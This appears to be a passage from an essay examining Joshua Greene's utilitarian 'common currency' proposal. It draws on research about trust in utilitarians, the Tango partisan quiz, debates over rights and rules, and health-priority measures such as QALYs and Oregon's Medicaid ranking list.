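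People who reject a sacrifice don't necessarily deserve the extra trust they receive. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, participants expected those who rejected a sacrifice to return more money in a game with real payments, but those who rejected it were no more trustworthy than those who accepted it. This finding doesn't help a utilitarian proposing a shared standard, because the other tribe will judge him before it finds out how he behaves.

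But willingness to sacrifice people is only one part of utilitarianism. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) distinguish instrumental harm, hurting some people to help more, from impartial beneficence, caring equally about everyone's welfare. In the first of their four studies, 192 participants read about a woman who could help either one relative or a larger number of strangers. In one version, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Participants then rated the woman from 1 to 7.

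| Rating | She helped her relative | She helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

People thought the impartial woman was just as moral and would make a better president, but they preferred the other woman as a friend. That is close to the division Greene proposes, with impartiality for disputes between groups and ordinary loyalties within one's own group.

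In late 2020, during the pandemic, a much larger team tested the distinction with 23,929 people in 22 countries (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*). Participants read about a leader who took a position on one of five dilemmas. Three concerned instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether to consider ending a lockdown, and whether to make people carry contact-tracing devices. The other two concerned impartial beneficence: whether a country should send protective equipment wherever people needed it most or keep it for its own citizens, and whether it should do the same with a new medicine.

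Some participants said how much they trusted the leader. Others voted for the person who would look after a group's donation to UNICEF and could secretly keep part of it. On both measures, endorsing instrumental harm reduced trust in leaders, while endorsing impartial beneficence increased it.

The vote is weaker evidence than it seems that people trust impartially beneficent leaders. Someone who would send medicine abroad is an obvious choice to manage money for the world's children, but might be less popular as a finance minister. The trust ratings don't have this problem. The lockdown dilemma is also an odd test of utilitarianism. The supposedly utilitarian leader argued that continued restrictions would do far more harm to overall well-being, but another utilitarian could have predicted the opposite and kept the schools shut. Participants who distrusted this leader may have objected to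 his forecast rather than his principle.

Another explanation for many of these results is that people trust those who agree with them. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, had 930 Americans play the money game with partners who had said whether they would divert gas from a ward of patients into a room with one soldier. Participants who would divert the gas tended to trust partners who agreed, and those who wouldn't tended to trust partners who refused. Most participants favoured diverting it, so utilitarians were trusted more on average. Participants also tended to trust partners who agreed with them in the footbridge case, where most people reject the utilitarian answer.

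If they are right, a shared standard will build trust mainly among people who already accept it. A northern councillor who concluded from the figures that common herds were best might gain the southerners' trust and lose his own people's. He would do better to propose equal concern for both tribes and rule out sacrificing anyone to increase total well-being, since the evidence suggests that people dislike a willingness to sacrifice others more than they dislike impartiality.

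### Winning a quiz together

Greene's group has since tried a different way to ease conflict between tribes, an online quiz called Tango. It pairs a Democrat with a Republican, both anonymous, who chat, answer timed questions and score as a team. *Defusing political animosity in the United States with a cooperative online quiz* (Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues, 2025), which Greene co-wrote, examines whether cooperation that benefits both sides can reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), players felt warmer towards the other party and were more generous with money towards its members.

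Slides that Greene prepared for the Harvard Alumni Association before the paper came out give figures for five randomised trials with 3,218 people in total. In one trial of 626 people, playing with a partner from the other party improved feelings towards that party by 9 degrees on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, which the slides equate with reversing about 19 years of growing animosity. Participants in that trial also divided $100 between the two sides, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision, and they gave the other side more after playing with one of its members. In another trial of 1,106 people, the game improved attitudes towards democracy. Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the work, says in *Tango Can a Game Help Heal Division* that effects of a single session lasted up to four months. Harvard used the game at its 2025 orientation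 for new students, and WVTF's *Can a trivia platform help people break their partisan echo chambers?* (2026) reported on it the following June.

These are impressive results for a single quiz, and more encouraging than anything in the research on explaining policies. But Tango doesn't ask players to agree on a moral standard or weigh anyone's happiness. Tango's *Our Approach* says the aim is to "win together by accepting facts, not reconciling values", and that the quiz isn't meant to change opinions on controversial topics. Greene's slides mention enjoying the game, feeling successful and perceiving mutual respect, all of which people can get from working together even if the only value they share is wanting to win. The design comes from research on cooperation and on friendly contact between groups. *Interventions to Reduce Animosity* (2022) sorts attempts to reduce partisan hostility by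 whether they work on people's thoughts, their relationships or institutions. Tango works mainly on relationships, while a common standard for choosing policies would have to work through thoughts and institutions.

Tango therefore supports Greene's account of how people cooperate within a group much more than his remedy for conflict between groups. The game seems to extend the feelings that hold a group together to someone outside it, at least for a while, without players first having to reason their way to a common currency. Greene's most successful practical test so far relies on the automatic settings he thought were bad at handling outsiders.

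He could reply that the players do have a common currency, points, and that it changes how they treat facts. Kahan's voter loses nothing by being wrong about guns. A Tango player who refuses to believe her partner's correct answer loses points, so she has a reason to accept an unwelcome fact from the other side. This suggests that people can follow evidence across party lines when they share a goal and being wrong hurts them. But the designers chose the goal. Both partners get the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and nobody has to ask whether points are what matters. The northerners and southerners, by contrast, have to choose between P, Q and R, which divide the gains differently, and part of their quarrel is about what to count.

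Researchers could separate the two explanations by having mixed pairs play the quiz and then make a real decision in which one partner's gain is the other's loss. Half of these pairs would be told to choose whatever does the most good overall. Other pairs would get the same decision and instructions without having played. If the instructions helped only pairs who had played together, that would suggest that a shared standard depends on trust that it can't create by itself.

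It would also fit the table of winters. The second northerner can't learn from a quiz how much to care about hunger compared with property, but a few evenings playing on the same team as the southerners who do the counting might make him believe their figures.

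## Rights, rules and public institutions

Greene doesn't want people to calculate the consequences of every decision. A shopper who asked whether stealing a bottle of wine would serve the greater good might well persuade himself that it would, since people are biased in their own favour and bad at predicting distant effects (p. 167). Greene therefore advises people to follow their moral instincts when they are tempted to put themselves ahead of their group, and to reason about welfare when groups disagree about how to live together (pp. 167-168).

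People can tell which situation they are in by whether the issue is controversial (p. 294). Nobody demonstrated outside the courthouse for the financier Bernie Madoff's right to defraud investors, so people can trust their instincts about fraud. Whole tribes disagree about abortion, and their opposing instincts can't all be right.

This test misses wrongs that hardly anyone objects to. In about 1785, when sex between men was punishable by death, Bentham searched for a utilitarian reason to punish it so severely and found none. Greene admires him for reaching by reasoning a conclusion that most people came to feel was right only two centuries later (p. 346). But the matter caused little controversy in 1785, so a person who followed Greene's rule would have trusted the general disgust. Greene could count the silent disagreement of the people a custom hurts, but someone would have to think about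 their welfare to notice it.

### Rights as shields and weapons

Greene thinks arguments about rights settle nothing, but he sees two uses for talking about rights (pp. 305-309). Rights can be shields for moral progress already made, and weapons for people whose opponents won't listen to reason. The American civil rights movement needed them as weapons. Utilitarian arguments for letting black citizens vote assumed that everyone's happiness counts equally, and segregationists rejected that assumption. By the 1950s the movement needed outsiders willing to use force on its behalf, and the language of rights moved them in a way that estimates of welfare would not have.

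His main example of a shield is the right not to be a slave. He opposes slavery because it causes far more misery than happiness. He asks anyone who doubts this whether they would spend half their life as a slave to earn an extra $50,000 a year in the other half (p. 278), and he expects everyone to refuse.

The question assumes one slave for every person who benefits, but changing the ratio does little to strengthen the case for slavery. If a thousand people shared the proceeds of one slave's labour, each would get about $50 a year instead of $50,000. People would then be choosing whether to spend a month of an eighty-year life in slavery for an extra $50 a year, and most would refuse that too. Medical experiments on captives are harder for Greene, because a million people can each get the full benefit of one discovery. Under his method, people would then ask whether they would accept about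 forty minutes of captivity and pain in return for a cure.

Greene thinks critics expect utilitarians to approve of slavery because the critics confuse happiness with wealth (pp. 279-284). He and the psychologist Jonathan Baron asked people how much they would like to live in various countries, given an equal chance of landing in the bottom, middle or top third of incomes. People cared more about an extra $10,000 at the bottom than higher up. They next rated the incomes from 0 to 100, spacing the ratings so that equal steps had equal value, and then judged countries described by these ratings instead of by dollars. A step from 0 to 25 should now have been worth as much as a step from 75 to 100, but people still gave the lower step more weight.

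Greene concludes that they were treating happiness like money. They may have been, but the first and last tasks involved a gamble and the middle one didn't. A person who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome could give all these answers without being confused, like the cautious herders who prefer a small, certain gain to an even chance of a large one.

### Whether such a right can do a right's job

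Greene admits that opposing slavery because its harms outweigh its benefits sounds uncomfortable, as though a clever enough argument might change his mind. He says his mind is closed, and he would delete an email arguing that slavery is sometimes justified, because treating the question as open does more harm than good. When he says that slavery violates fundamental human rights, he compares himself to someone making a wedding vow (pp. 307-308). A groom who promises "till death do us part" knows that some marriages end in divorce, but he is expressing a commitment, and saying that the marriage will very probably last would express it poorly.

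A right has to protect people when somebody has a plausible argument for violating it. Suppose a council learns that experiments on ten prisoners would probably lead to a vaccine that saves thousands. A believer in rights will say the council may not use the prisoners this way. Greene can say that officials who look for exceptions will find far too many, and that people would live in fear of a state that seized its citizens. These are good reasons to refuse, and they would protect the prisoners in nearly every real case.

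The protection is weaker if the council can keep the experiments secret, because nobody would then be afraid and one of Greene's two reasons would no longer apply. The comparison with a wedding vow doesn't help either. A bride can rely on a vow partly because she chose a husband who would feel bound by it, but the prisoners didn't choose the officials they have to rely on.

Greene's shields also depend on the advantage Rosenqvist saw in rights, which is that they do not change when people's forecasts do. Greene dislikes this when a tribe invokes a right to avoid looking at evidence, but a shield against slavery would be useless if each new study could change it. He wants rights to be rigid only on settled matters, by which he means those where agreement is common enough for practical and political purposes. But in many places slavery was once settled in that sense, and slave owners appealed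 to their property rights. Greene would need to add that the agreement must survive impartial reasoning about welfare.

### Rules that people follow for their own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the utilitarian advice to follow familiar rules back to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that people should frame rules for the good of mankind and then let the rule shape their practice. Full rule-consequentialists hold that breaking a good rule is wrong even when breaking it would do more good. Greene uses rules only as guides, so he has to explain why anyone should stick to one when it clearly does harm.

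Hare faced the same problem in *Moral Thinking*. He distinguished an intuitive level, at which people follow simple principles and feel guilty about breaking them, from a critical level, at which they choose those principles by their effects and decide what to do when two of them conflict. An archangel with perfect knowledge and no selfishness would think only critically, but human beings need both levels. For Hare, people can need critical thinking because their own principles conflict, while Greene is mainly concerned with a northerner who is comfortable with his principles and meets a southerner who rejects them.

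Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that on Greene's own premises people should drop utilitarian reasoning from private life altogether. He considers a taxi driver whose passenger runs off without paying. Going to the police would cost her more in lost work than the fare is worth, and it would not noticeably affect what other passengers expect, since they would never hear about it. She would do more good by continuing to work and giving the money to charity. But if every driver reasoned this way, passengers would learn that they could ride free, and everyone would be worse off.

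Drivers' anger solves the problem, because angry people punish cheats whether or not they gain by it. Greene makes the same point with a story about two criminals, Art and Bud (p. 40). Art threatens to punish Bud if he confesses, but once Bud has confessed, Art gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Art can make the threat believable by programming an unstoppable robot to punish Bud if he confesses.

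Freiman objects to Greene's description of the taste for justice as a "useful illusion". A driver who thinks of her anger in this way will set it aside whenever punishing does no good, and passengers who know this will not be deterred. Freiman concludes that people must believe their ordinary moral rules are correct, not just useful, and can reserve utilitarian reasoning for designing institutions.

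He may overstate how much belief is necessary. A furious driver will chase a passenger down the street whatever her theory of ethics. But her fury will fade during three hours in a police station, and by then she might need to believe that the passenger deserves punishment to keep going. Freiman's sharp division between private conduct and institutions is also hard to maintain, because institutions act through people. A bailiff who evicts a family under a policy that raises total welfare is acting for an institution, but he is also personally putting children out on the street.

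### Who gets to know the reasons

In a review of *Moral Tribes*, Kevin Tobia suggested that if feelings are useful, perhaps people should also rely on them in dealings between tribes. Kraaijeveld and Sauer call this the automatic-mode objection. Slow reasoning takes a lot of effort, and the happiness of future generations presumably counts, so the best way to produce happiness in the long run might be to train people's descendants to have quick emotional reactions that suit life among many tribes.

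Kraaijeveld and Sauer reply that someone first has to work out which emotions to instil, and that this takes reasoning. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to feel the right things about future people, for example, and experience may only entrench each tribe's own view. The reply shows that reasoning has to come first, which Tobia could accept, but not that most people should do any of it. The success of the Tango quiz, in which partners warmed to each other without discussing morality, suggests that Tobia may be right about what works.

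It would then be natural for a few people to do the reasoning and train everyone else's feelings. Bernard Williams, who argued against utilitarianism in his 1973 book with Smart, called this arrangement "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. The governors know that the rules are justified only by their effects, while the people they govern simply believe in the rules. Sidgwick had accepted something like this. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians might do well to keep this opinion fairly quiet.

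Williams doubted that having the same person think at both levels would help. He argued that people who see their own loyalty or honesty as a device for producing welfare will find it hard to stay loyal and honest in the way that produces welfare. Freiman notes that his own argument resembles this objection.

Secrecy would be self-defeating for Greene, because he recommends utilitarianism as a standard that rival groups can use together. If utilitarianism is true, secrecy is perhaps only an unattractive consequence of it. A southerner who loses a dispute has to be able to see how the council counted his welfare. If he suspects that officials have secret reasons, he is like the northerner who thought the southerners faked their winter reports, and no result will persuade him. Greene also rejects rule by an elite. He writes that there is no "official Utilitarian Decider with a fancy hat", and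 that experience favours representative democracy with a free press and widespread education (p. 169). According to Freiman, Greene's dissertation also endorses Rawls's requirement that moral principles be public.

Public rules can still have utilitarian reasons behind them. A council could announce that nobody may be used in experiments without consent, explain that people who fear their government live badly, and give an independent court the power to stop any official who decides that a case is an exception. The court would be a real version of Art's robot. Citizens wouldn't have to forget why the rule exists, because the officials who might be tempted to break it could not override the court. This does much of what Freiman wants without asking anyone to believe something for the sake of its effects, though it still depends on judges who will apply the rule without weighing the consequences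 of each case.

### A theory for officials

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), argues that philosophers have spent a century defending utilitarianism where it is weakest, as a guide to personal conduct. They discuss whether an individual should send food to the starving when they should ask whether a society should reform the arrangements that leave people without food. He thinks utilitarianism itself tells people to rely on rules and good character in private life, but that the circumstances of public life make it "almost indecent to apply any other" theory.

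One of these circumstances is that officials know less about individuals than about groups. A health minister knows roughly how many children out of a million a vaccine will save, but not which ones, whereas a mother knows what her own child needs. Officials also have to make general rules, and they spend public money, so favouring their own families would be corruption. All this suits a theory that is concerned with totals and treats people impartially. Goodin's *Government house utilitarianism* (2010) adds that a devastating criticism of one version of utilitarianism may not apply to another. Williams objects to secrecy and contempt for the governed, and a health service that publishes its calculations need not be guilty of either.

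Goodin's argument justifies impartiality better than it justifies adding up welfare. An official who knows only averages could still give extra weight to people who are badly off, and some of the institutions that come closest to using a common measure of welfare do this.

### Pricing a year of life

Health services often count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. To place a condition in between, researchers might ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If people say seven, a year with it counts as 0.7. A treatment that moves a patient from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years produces 2 QALYs.

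In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. For many years it generally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States over medicines. Since 2022 NICE has multiplied QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for patients with severe conditions, which gives the badly off limited priority in a calculation that is otherwise close to utilitarian.

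In 2021 the UK Treasury went beyond health and published guidance on the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. It recommended valuing each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a befriending service raised 1,000 lonely people's satisfaction by half a point for two years, it would produce 1,000 WELLBYs, worth £13 million. The guidance supplements the Treasury's older methods of appraising spending. An official who uses it assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone and everywhere on the scale, which is still in doubt. But she has to choose between the befriending service and a new road somehow, and her assumption is at least explicit, so both sides can challenge it.

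### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to give a measure like this a much larger role. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Seven-year-old Coby Howard died of leukaemia while his family was trying to raise money for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a doctor and president of the state senate, argued that Oregon should insure everyone below the poverty line and, if money was short, cover fewer treatments instead of fewer people. A 1989 law set up a commission to rank treatments.

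The commission began with the standard method of dividing the cost of each service by its expected health benefit, which Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process*. If a state then pays for services in order, starting with the lowest cost per unit of benefit, until its money runs out, it gets the most health it can for its budget. Panels of doctors estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment. To find out how bad the outcomes were, the commission had interviewers telephone about a thousand Oregonians, who rated descriptions of symptoms and limitations from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Asking about every possible state of health would have been impractical. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), just five aspects of health with three levels each produce 243 combinations.

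The commission released its first list in 1990, with more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. Hadorn drew attention to some neighbouring entries.

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life (0 to 1) | Years it lasts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | 376 |
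| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 377 |

All four treatments cost roughly $120 per QALY. Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can both be fatal. The public and the press were appalled that a state would rank tooth caps above a life-saving operation, and the commission also found the results unacceptable.

The arithmetic wasn't absurd. For the price of one operation for ectopic pregnancy, Oregon could cap about 105 teeth, and by these figures either would produce about 34 QALYs. But people rejected the idea that enough capped teeth could equal a woman's life, much as opponents of adding deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a life. Hadorn thought the method had failed because a count of QALYs leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's sense that they must save an identifiable person from death if they can.

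Other critics blamed bad data, and there is good evidence for that too. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with published economic studies, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for the 1990 list was -0.08. People rejected that list for following cost-effectiveness too closely, but it was almost unrelated to cost-effectiveness as economists elsewhere had measured it. Better data would probably have moved surgery for ectopic pregnancy far up the list. But some cheap treatment for a minor complaint would still have outranked some expensive treatment that kept people alive, and people would have raised the same objection.

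The commission started again. It sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked these by their value to the individual and to society and by how necessary they seemed. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, and treatments that do little or no good came near the end. Within categories it considered benefits and, to a small extent, costs. It then moved individual items by hand where the order still looked wrong. The list of February 1991 had 709 entries, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. According to Tengs and colleagues, this list had a correlation of +0.39 with economists' published estimates, so it matched them better than the earlier list, which the commission had tried to calculate instead of adjusting by judgement.

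The Oregonians' second method resembles the rule the herders would probably choose, which is to produce as much happiness as possible within limits set by other values. Oregonians could agree to compare benefits, but they would not let the total benefit decide whether to save a life. The plan eventually brought insurance to many people who had none.

The measure itself also caused a moral dispute. The ratings came from the general public, and people without a disability often think life with one is worse than disabled people report. If a year in a wheelchair counts as 0.8, saving a wheelchair user's life for twenty years produces 16 QALYs, and saving someone else's produces 20. In August 1992 the federal health department refused to approve Oregon's plan, saying it discriminated against disabled people. Here a right served as what Greene calls a shield, against a measure of welfare. Oregon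 stopped using the survey ratings, and the plan began in 1994. The argument was still going in 2024, when a legislative committee backed a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking altogether. A campaigner's testimony, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, cited the federal letter of 1992.

Oregon is the only state with such a list, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update* notes that the line between what the state covers and what it usually doesn't has not moved since 2012. The federal government has told Oregon to stop using the list in this way by 1 January 2027. In a clarification to legislators, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) reported that the state will no longer be able to refuse a treatment because of its rank. It will instead have to group services into categories set by the federal government and decide which ones to cover.
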